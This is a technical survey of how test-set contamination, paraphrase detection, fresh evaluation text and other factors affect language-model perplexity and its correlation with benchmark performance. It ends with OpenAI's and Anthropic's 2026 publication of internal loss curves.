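Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, deliberately added test text to the training data. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They used only ordinary text for one version. For a second, they added the text of every test example, and for a third, they added that text followed by the test prompt and the correct answer.

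On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the three versions scored 9.07, 9.78 and 11.45 out of 100. Including the answers therefore helped more than including the passages alone. In LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test, by contrast, the missing word comes from the book itself, so any copy of the book also contains the answer.

Jiang and colleagues also reported that scores improved with up to about ten copies and then got worse, sometimes falling below those of the uncontaminated model. This pattern is doubtful because the models were close to random guessing on two of the four tests. They scored about 23 percent on MMLU, which has four choices per question, and between 48 and 55 percent on a test with two choices per question.

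Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found no such decline with up to 144 copies. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, scattered copies of some of them through the training data and held back 10,000 others. The models answered by choosing the option they considered most probable. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio recommended in a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

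| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

(The paper gives the third level as 36 copies in its description of the method.)

With four copies of the questions in its training data, the smallest model did almost as well on them as a model six times its size did on unseen questions. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions would make up only 0.003 percent of the training data. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

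The effect grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of training data. When all the models were trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it was trained on about 5 billion tokens, but made no measurable difference at 37 billion.

By this standard, GPT-3 was vulnerable to overlap because it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which left little other text to dilute the copies.

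### How models forget test questions

Bordt and colleagues also tested whether a model forgets questions it saw early in training. They inserted all the copies between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens of a model with 124 million parameters. After another 2.5 billion tokens of new text, the model was still better at the questions it had seen. After 12.5 billion, it had no advantage, even on questions it had seen 144 times. But when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the advantage never disappeared completely.

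They repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, starting from a partly trained version. Training on four copies of the questions from four benchmarks raised its average accuracy by 17 points. After another 13 percent of the remaining training time, 87 percent of this gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, about 2 points of the gain remained.

Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, explains part of the forgetting. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and the weight decay setting is 0.1, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − 0.0003 × 0.1, or 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, only about 5 percent of an earlier adjustment directly remains. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from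 Meta, had forgotten the first tenth of its training data. They couldn't afford to test this estimate directly, and an early adjustment can also influence later ones.

A year later, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, Wikipedia passages, test questions and other texts into the training data, and chose at random whether each would occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, the inserted texts were no easier on average than those left out.

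A single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks when the models were trained on 100 billion tokens. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had less effect on nearly every test. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the smaller ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran many experiments during the training of one 1-billion-parameter model, also found that contamination has more effect with more copies and that models can forget it.

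The timing of the copies also made a large difference. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but that it memorized more when the texts were inserted only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues had instead found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training. The two results may be compatible, because Bordt and colleagues placed copies at random over the whole run, so few questions would have had all their copies near the end.

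Overlap is still a concern for developers of large models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their prompts. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions anyway, but the models clearly hadn't forgotten them. Websites keep republishing popular benchmarks, so new copies may appear in the data throughout a model's training.

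### Why perplexity reacts before answers do

Memorization can lower a model's perplexity long before it changes the model's answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured both using MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems.

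With up to ten copies, the models solved hardly more problems than they did with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. But a single copy lowered the loss of almost all the models on the official solutions to below 3.594 nats per token. The researchers had estimated from the uncontaminated models that, without contamination, no amount of computing power could bring the loss below that level.

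They conclude that one copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of computing power. That conclusion depends on extending a trend from very small models to infinity, and the estimated floor, a perplexity of 36, is probably much too high. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reports about 0.48 bits per byte for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, on newly published mathematics papers. At three bytes per token, that would be a loss of about 1 nat, or a perplexity of about 2.7. The papers aren't the same kind of text as the MATH solutions, but the difference in perplexity is very large. The safer conclusion is that one copy measurably affects the loss but barely changes the number of correct solutions.

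Wei and colleagues saw a similar delay with Wikipedia passages. Four copies significantly lowered the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but the model did not reproduce noticeably more of the text word for word until there were 16 copies.

Overlap can lower perplexity without changing a cloze score, because every token counts towards perplexity, while a cloze test scores only whether the model ranks the right word first. Suppose that seeing a passage once makes each of its tokens 10 percent more probable. The loss falls by 0.095 nats per token and the perplexity by 9 percent. In a LAMBADA passage where the right word is "Gabriel", its probability might rise from 0.30 to 0.33. The model's answer becomes correct if it gives "Heather" 0.31, but stays wrong if it gives "Heather" 0.40.

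With many copies, however, a one-word or multiple-choice answer is easier to memorize than a long solution. Four copies raised scores by up to 20 points in Bordt and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, while ten copies barely raised scores on MATH. A model that has to write hundreds of tokens from memory can make a mistake at any of them. On MATH, sampling the models' words more randomly removed most of the benefit of memorization, especially for longer solutions.

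A model may also be unable to use what it has memorized when the format changes. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of what a word in a sentence refers to, into training data, either as complete sentences with the gap filled in or as multiple-choice questions with their answers. Models tested in the format they hadn't seen did worse on these questions than on new ones.

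The models also did worse on a WinoGrande question when they had seen the other question in its pair. The two questions in a pair differ slightly but have opposite answers. For example, "The vase didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too big" has the answer "vase", but changing "big" to "small" makes the answer "box". A model that has memorized one answer may give it for both.

These results make OpenAI's decisions about GPT-3 look reasonable. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, and about that many copies lowered the loss in Wei and colleagues' experiment, so a perplexity on WikiText-103 would have been hard to trust. For LAMBADA, a gain of a point or two from overlap is still plausible, because GPT-3 was trained on the sources containing the novels about twice at most. But no experiment has tested a model close to GPT-3's size with so little training text per parameter.

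### Searching for copies and paraphrases

Jiang and colleagues used the usual rules based on n-gram overlap to delete supposedly contaminated documents from their training data. In some runs they removed over 30 percent of the tokens and the scores remained similar, so many of the deleted documents evidently had little to do with the test.

They also criticized the practice of comparing clean and flagged test examples, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. They grouped SQuAD's questions by their overlap with the training data, then tested the model that had seen all the answers. It scored 9.92 on the cleanest group and 10.21 on the most contaminated, even though contamination had clearly raised its score overall.

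This result is weaker evidence against the comparison than it seems. The overlap percentages are the same for the contaminated and uncontaminated models, so the search apparently ignored the copies the researchers had inserted. The contaminated model had been trained on the answers for every group, so there was no reason to expect it to score much higher on one group than another. The experiment shows what happens when a search misses the relevant copies, but it doesn't show that the comparison fails when the search finds them.

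In 2024, Aaditya Singh and colleagues proposed a more direct way to judge searches for overlap. They argued that a measure of overlap is useful only if models benefit from the examples it flags, according to *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), a paper by a different Singh. A rule that flags half of a test set may be less informative than one that flags a tenth, if models score higher only on the examples flagged by the second rule.

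Suffix arrays, which Lee and colleagues used to find repeated text, have made exact searches of very large collections practical. A suffix array lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order. For "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To find "nan", a program checks the middle of the list, determines which half the string must be in and repeats the process on that half. Searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 such steps. Endings that start with the same phrase are next to each other, so the program can also count the copies. The Bloom filters that OpenAI used for GPT-2 couldn't do this, and the experiments show how much the count matters.

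Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, uses suffix arrays to search trillions of tokens. It can also predict the next token without a neural network, by finding the longest run of words leading up to that token that also occurs in the collection, then predicting whatever came next there. This was right for 47 percent of the tokens in human-written text. The method has no useful perplexity because it often gives the actual next token a probability of zero, but mixing its predictions with a neural model's gave a lower perplexity than the neural model alone. Much ordinary text is therefore predictable from stored text alone, even when the passage as a whole is not a copy.

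An exact search still misses paraphrases. *LeakScale* describes a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which reworded and translated test questions got past such filters and still inflated scores. Newer tools also look for similar meanings. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a program that searches trillion-token collections and allows words to differ. The paper lists 36 possible cases of contamination that only this softer search flagged. A person who checked the matches confirmed that in several cases the training text had the same meaning as the test question.

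Such paraphrases are more common for some benchmarks than for others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The search found many exact copies and a few paraphrases of problems from ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. It found nothing resembling the problems in MuSR, another reasoning test, in either the pretraining sample or the later training data.

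The effect of paraphrases is less clear. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded MMLU questions, and the models failed to answer the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on the original MATH problems, and the models solved almost none of the reworded versions. Models did better with facts about people. After training on several versions of an invented biography, the models in *Hubble* could often answer new questions about the person.

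*LeakScale* reports that seeing a task in training raised accuracy almost as much when the task was reworded. Singh gave each task an arbitrary code and four possible answers, and made the right answer impossible to work out without having seen it in training. He further trained two existing models, with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters, on half of the tasks at a time. Having seen a task raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, or by 3.2 to 10.3 points if he reworded it. But each code still went with the same answer, so a model could ignore the wording and recall the answer from the code. Ordinary test questions have no code, so the results from pretraining are probably a better guide to them. However, those results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may learn more from a paraphrase.

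### Testing on text written after training

One way to avoid these problems is to test models on text written after their training ended. Tan and colleagues collected 7,000 samples of news, fiction, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and code published in July 2026, and tested 80 open base models on them. They report the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original, so 0.60 bits per byte is 7.5 percent. Gemma-4-31B had the best average, at 6.00 percent. It scored 3.16 percent on C++ code and 9.17 percent on English fiction.

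Even recently published text may not be new to a model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always say when their training data ends, and that a recent text may be a copy of an older one. For example, a program uploaded in July may include functions that programmers have been copying for years.

New text can also be easier or harder to predict than old text. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a compression program that uses a small language model released in October 2024. The program compressed a British government report from October 2025 to 0.723 bits per byte, but a standard test file of 19th-century fiction only to 0.918. The paper takes this as confirmation that memorization isn't the main reason for the program's good results on standard tests. But technical reports repeat many terms and phrases, so the model could have memorized some of the fiction and still predicted the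 report better.

AI-written text in a test set can also lower a model's perplexity. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), GPT-2's perplexity was 30.2 on machine-written text and 40.0 on human writing. If a fifth of the tokens in a new test set came from such machine-written text, the perplexity would fall from 40.0 to 37.8 without any improvement in the model. The drop might be even larger for models trained on a lot of AI-written text.

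The mix of text that a model was trained on can evidently matter more than its age. Lazaridou and colleagues found that older models do badly on news because they know nothing about recent events. But in July 2026, Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, compressed the news to 7.99 percent of its size, while the newer Qwen3-14B compressed it less, to 8.35 percent. On Python code, Qwen3-14B did much better, at 4.52 percent against 5.62. The overall ranking therefore depends on which kinds of text the testers include, and five of the 14 categories in this test are code.

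Developers may add a new test set to their training data as soon as it is public, so Tan and colleagues plan to replace the texts regularly. Scores from different years will then come from different texts, so the only safe way to compare an old model with a new one will be to run both on the same set.

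## Studies comparing perplexity with performance on tasks

Keeping test text out of the training data makes perplexity a fair measure of how well a model predicts text. But most people want a model to answer questions, write programs or solve problems. To find out whether models that predict text better also do better on such tasks, researchers measure the perplexity of several models on ordinary text and compare it with the models' task scores. They often report a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Because lower perplexity is better and higher task scores are better, −1 means the two measures agree perfectly.

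### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

The best evidence that perplexity tracks capability comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area, the researchers collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text, using web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They chose the newest text they could find to limit overlap with the training data. They measured bits per character because the models had different tokenizers, and they gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens.

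The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. A straight line through the results predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 points. The overall correlation is based on at most 19 models, because the other 12 were specialist models tested only on code or only on mathematics.

With an error of 3.1 points, the line can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. If the errors for two models are independent and the line predicts that one will score two points higher, the other will actually score higher about a third of the time.

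Huang and colleagues left three models from Alibaba's Qwen series out of the mathematics result. These models assigned unusually high probability to even the least predictable words of some benchmark questions, which suggests they had trained on those questions. They also scored higher than the fitted line predicted. Dropping outliers makes any correlation look better, but the researchers had evidence of contamination that didn't depend on the scores. Other models that score far above the line may be worth checking for contamination too.

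### Within one family and across families

Most earlier studies compared models from one family, or saved versions of one model at different points in training. Such models share their training data and tokenizer, so a lower loss mostly reflects a larger model or longer training, and both tend to improve performance on all tasks. In Greene's compression experiment, the three Qwen3 models ranked in the same order on the news articles, a papal encyclical and *Finnegans Wake*, with larger models doing better. The choice of text matters more when comparing models from different families. Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B, for example, ranked in opposite orders on news and Python code.

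*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found an especially close relationship between bits per byte on validation text and average accuracy on five tasks, including LAMBADA. The researchers trained their own models, which differed in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of training text, and the results for all of them followed a single curve.

Researchers often describe such a curve with a formula like this:

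score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

They fit the constants a, b and c to the results of small models and use them to predict the scores of larger ones. If a is 300, c is −1 and b is 25 (the score for random guessing among four options), a fall in loss from 2.5 to 2.0 nats raises the score from about 50 to 66, and a further fall to 1.5 raises it to 92.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that used this formula. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fluctuated, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

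The validation text could also change which training data looked better. When the researchers measured perplexity on C4, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve relating perplexity to performance on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given perplexity. The C4 models had seen a different mix of text, so their perplexity on code was a poor guide to their performance on HellaSwag, where they had to finish a story.

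Loss may still be related to scores on the other 61 percent of tasks. Lourie and colleagues found no trend for one set of models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because the models' losses were too similar. A set with a wider range of losses did show a trend. Scores on single tasks are also noisy. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) followed a model with 13 billion parameters and found that its scores fluctuated throughout training in every category except translation. No measure of loss could predict that noise, but averaging over many tasks, as Huang and colleagues did, removes much of it.

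Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker correlation among newer models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text and compared this ranking with the models' results on six difficult benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order.

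This doesn't contradict the correlation of −0.93, because Huang and colleagues tested only base models. Later training on problems and solutions can make a model better at mathematics but no better, and possibly worse, at predicting web pages. Differences between the families' tokenizers could also be part of the explanation, since they would have distorted the ranking if Patel and colleagues averaged the loss per token.

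### Equal loss but different results

Two models can even have the same loss and differ on tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to fill in a missing word in a sentence. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories. These are the results for one language, whose lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats:

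| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss but the worst task scores. It contained the right prediction for every gap but none of the grammatical features that an ordinary model develops to make its predictions. In other experiments, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and some models kept improving at the tasks after their loss stopped falling.

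Liu and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around a model's parameters. Many parameter settings give the same loss, but around some the loss is flat, so small changes hardly affect it, while around others it rises steeply. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7 percent and the deliberately harmed one 50.2 percent, and the measured curvature of the loss was more than twice as high for the harmed model. Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, standard training keeps moving towards flatter settings after it reaches the lowest loss.

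The result matters mainly when someone trains a model further or uses its internal representations. Models that reach the lowest possible loss all give the same probabilities, so they would fill in gaps the same way. Models of real text are also much harder to train to that point.

A lower loss does not always mean better performance on tasks in ordinary models either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models that differed in weight decay. After further training on reasoning tasks, models with a lower pretraining loss tended to do better. But in three of the five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always produce the best final model.

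### A few tokens that decide the answer

Perplexity gives every token the same weight, even if only a few of them matter for a task. Suppose a report of 1,000 tokens contains two five-digit reference numbers that were first mentioned many pages earlier, and each digit is one token. Then ten tokens test whether a model can look back and find the numbers, while the other 990 are ordinary prose.

| | Loss on 990 ordinary tokens | Loss on 10 digits | Average loss | Perplexity |
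|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 nats | 0.10 nats | 1.981 nats | 7.25 |
| Model B | 1.90 nats | 3.00 nats | 1.911 nats | 6.76 |

Model A gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.90 and would copy both numbers correctly. Model B gives each correct digit a probability of 0.05, which is worse than guessing at random among ten digits. Model B's perplexity is still 7 percent lower, because it predicts the other 990 tokens slightly better and its much worse predictions affect only ten. The two perplexities would be equal only if Model B's loss on each digit rose to 10 nats, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The Children's Book Test avoids a similar imbalance by scoring names separately from prepositions.

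Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found this problem in real models. They measured perplexity on long government reports and compared it with scores on three sets of long-context tasks. They also tried a measure of their own, LongPPL, which counts only the tokens that depend on distant text:

| Correlation with | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
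|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

A separate, strong model predicts each token twice, first with the full preceding text and then with only the last 4,096 tokens. LongPPL keeps a token if the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable as the shorter text does and gives it a probability of more than about 0.14. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. The tester then calculates the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens.

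*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the method to 10,000 government reports of about 32,700 tokens each and kept only 1.42 percent of the tokens. If losing access to distant text raised a model's loss on those tokens by 3 nats, its overall perplexity would rise by only about 4 percent. This helps explain why, in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2 had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for long texts, even though it can read only 4,096 tokens at a time.

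Distant text does have some effect on ordinary perplexity. According to *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, earlier studies consistently found that perplexity falls as models read more of a document, even between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues in which perplexity was again a useful guide to task performance when they compared different ways of extending the same base model's context. Using the same base model removed differences between base models, which can easily hide the small effect of distant text.

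However, using the same training data and tokenizer isn't always enough. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of longer text. The models differed mainly in four design choices taken from well-known open models, including limiting most layers to the last 4,096 tokens and sharing parameters between parts of the attention mechanism.

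After this training, scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Pretraining loss explained only 29 percent of the variation, and loss during the training on longer text explained 6 percent. (By the same measure, a correlation of −0.93 explains 86 percent.) Among perplexities on 11 kinds of text, perplexity on a sample of WikiText explained the most, 39 percent. The number of the four design choices that a model used explained 67 percent. The choices had little effect on short texts, but in combination they made it much harder for a model to find something far back in a long one.

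LongPPL also has limits. The model that chooses the tokens must be good at using long texts, and Fang and colleagues found that letting each model choose its own tokens didn't work. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skipped documents with fewer than ten chosen tokens because the results were unstable. The method also has no advantage on short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compared ways of writing out short chains of reasoning, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62.

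### Low-perplexity text that repeats itself

Perplexity can also describe text that a model has written, using the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Here a low score can be a bad sign. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages in several ways. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row:

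| How the text was written | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always taking the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Drawing tokens at random by probability | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several possible continuations and follows the most probable ones. In one example, it made GPT-2 write the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition made the next one more probable. Drawing tokens at random avoids this but sometimes picks a very unlikely word, and the text soon stops making sense. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 percent. Its output was close to human writing on both measures.

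People don't write the most predictable text, because there is little point in telling readers what they already expect. A model that predicts human writing well should therefore give high probabilities to many ordinary words and some probability to unexpected ones.

All the machine-written passages came from the same model, so its perplexity on held-out text was the same throughout. The results are therefore not evidence that a model with lower perplexity on held-out text is worse. They do show that GPT-2 assigned far too high a probability to a loop continuing. People seldom write loops, so this error barely raised its perplexity on human text.

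Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced much of the repetition in generated text to repetition in the training data. When they made models attend less to repeated words during training, repetitive loops became much rarer. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents small models for reading scanned documents, still treats endless repetition as a problem and argues that how a program picks tokens is only one of its causes.

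### Confidence and accuracy

Perplexity can favour a less accurate model even when every token matters equally, as with the two imaginary models tested on LAMBADA. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show how this depends on the models' confidence. They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability, q. If the model is right in a share a of cases, then:

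log-perplexity = −a × ln q − (1 − a) × ln(1 − q)

Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its log-perplexity is 0.470 and its perplexity is 1.60. A second model is right 85 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80. Its log-perplexity is 0.431 and its perplexity is 1.54, so choosing by perplexity would select the less accurate model. The first model would have to be right 90.8 percent of the time to match the second model's perplexity, because each mistake made with 99 percent confidence has a loss of 4.6 nats.

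Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the model. Someone who relies on its probabilities, for example to decide which answers to check, has good reason to penalize confident mistakes, but the penalty is misleading for someone who sees only the chosen answers. In this simple case, a tester could easily correct for it by first adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy. No answers would change, but the perplexities would be 1.38 and 1.53, and the more accurate model would have the lower one.

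Veličković and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of Transformers, a model that can confidently copy strings of zeros and ones of a certain pattern at any length must copy some other long strings wrongly, with almost no increase in log-perplexity. For instance, a model that has learned to copy 10,000 zeros may also write 10,000 zeros when the last digit should be a one. If it gave that one a probability of 1 in 1,000, the mistake would add 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.0007 nats to the log-perplexity, which is the average loss per digit.

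The proof shows that such mistakes must exist, but not how often they change which model looks best. To investigate, the researchers trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 training steps. On strings as short as those in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The versions had become more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate. This is a single artificial task, but it suggests that perplexity is least reliable when the test differs from anything in the model's training data.

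### Measuring loss on the right text

One way to address these problems is to measure loss on text that resembles the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. When models had to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, their scores correlated more closely with compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with compression of either alone. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether findings about ordinary language apply to code, since code has strict rules and little ambiguity.

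A more direct method is to measure the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports this loss in bits per byte. The method is most useful for small models on hard tasks. Suppose one model gives the correct solution a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in a thousand. Both will usually fail, so they have about the same accuracy, even though the second is closer to solving the task. The paper found that bits per byte distinguished real differences between models from noise better than accuracy did.

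*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used the method to choose a batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. For models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, bits per byte on the answers generally gave smoother curves than accuracy. Where the curves had a clear minimum, it fell at about the same batch size as the minimum for ordinary validation loss.

But when Bertsch and colleagues used the method for 16 short benchmarks, the average explained only 17 percent of the variation in long-context scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo's formula implies that a model can also lower its loss on an answer without getting better at choosing between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The experiment with copies of the MATH test showed that this loss is also very sensitive to contamination.

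Patel and colleagues recorded how models predicted the last 1,000 tokens of worked solutions written by three strong models. A version of loss that gave more weight to some of these tokens did no better than loss on web text, with an average rank correlation of 0.33. They then calculated 80 statistics, such as how often the next token of the solution was among a model's top five choices, and used four benchmarks to learn how to combine them. The average rank correlation on the two remaining benchmarks was 0.81, and a combination of only three statistics reached 0.78. This is a large improvement, but it comes from only 18 models and six benchmarks, and the method requires some existing benchmark scores.

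## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: loss curves as a measure of progress

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining loss of their strongest models, so most studies of perplexity and capability have relied on open ones. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs. On November 22, Pachocki gave OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use such figures to agree on limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shared Anthropic's curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

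### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

Pachocki thinks most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of text. If he is right, the way to track progress in AI is to measure how well models predict text. OpenAI does this with log-perplexity, the average loss per token, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase.

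overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, from which one can calculate the perplexities:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

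The small gaps in loss add up because they apply to every token. In a file of 1,000 tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token lowers the total loss by 150 nats, which makes that exact file about 10^65 times as probable.

Pachocki's expected range, 0.68 to 0.70, lies around a perplexity of 2, or one bit per token. There is no known reason to expect anything special there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an issue of an AI newsletter, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for this range is therefore an extrapolation from a few earlier models.

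Raschka finds it fascinating how well the figure still correlates with how good the models seem in practice, even though it measures prediction and not success at tasks. He would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates. With dates alone, a reader can't tell whether a lower loss came from a larger training run or a better method.

### A test set that only OpenAI can see

OpenAI had been using its own code for this purpose well before 2026. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes with quotations from the team that built that model, records the reason: the team knew that the internal codebase was "not out there" and considered it the best held-out text they had. They even joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.)

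This avoids the problem that forced OpenAI to withdraw the Wikipedia benchmarks for GPT-3. Websites can't republish code they have never had, so new copies don't turn up in web crawls, and no one has to search trillions of tokens for paraphrases.

Testing on a company's private code doesn't fully prevent train-test overlap. Company codebases often include open-source libraries, which a model may have seen many times in training. A developer could also train a model on its own code, deliberately or by accident. If researchers test on the same code repeatedly, they can end up choosing designs that suit that code in particular, and the joke about monorepo loss suggests that OpenAI's researchers watch this score closely.

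Outsiders can't search the test set for open-source code or find out how much of the set was written by AI. If earlier OpenAI models wrote part of it, that part may be unusually easy for later ones to predict.

Readers can't run another company's model on OpenAI's code. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' values aren't comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, explains that readers can compare only the slopes. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because loss on a codebase with more boilerplate starts lower and has less room to fall.

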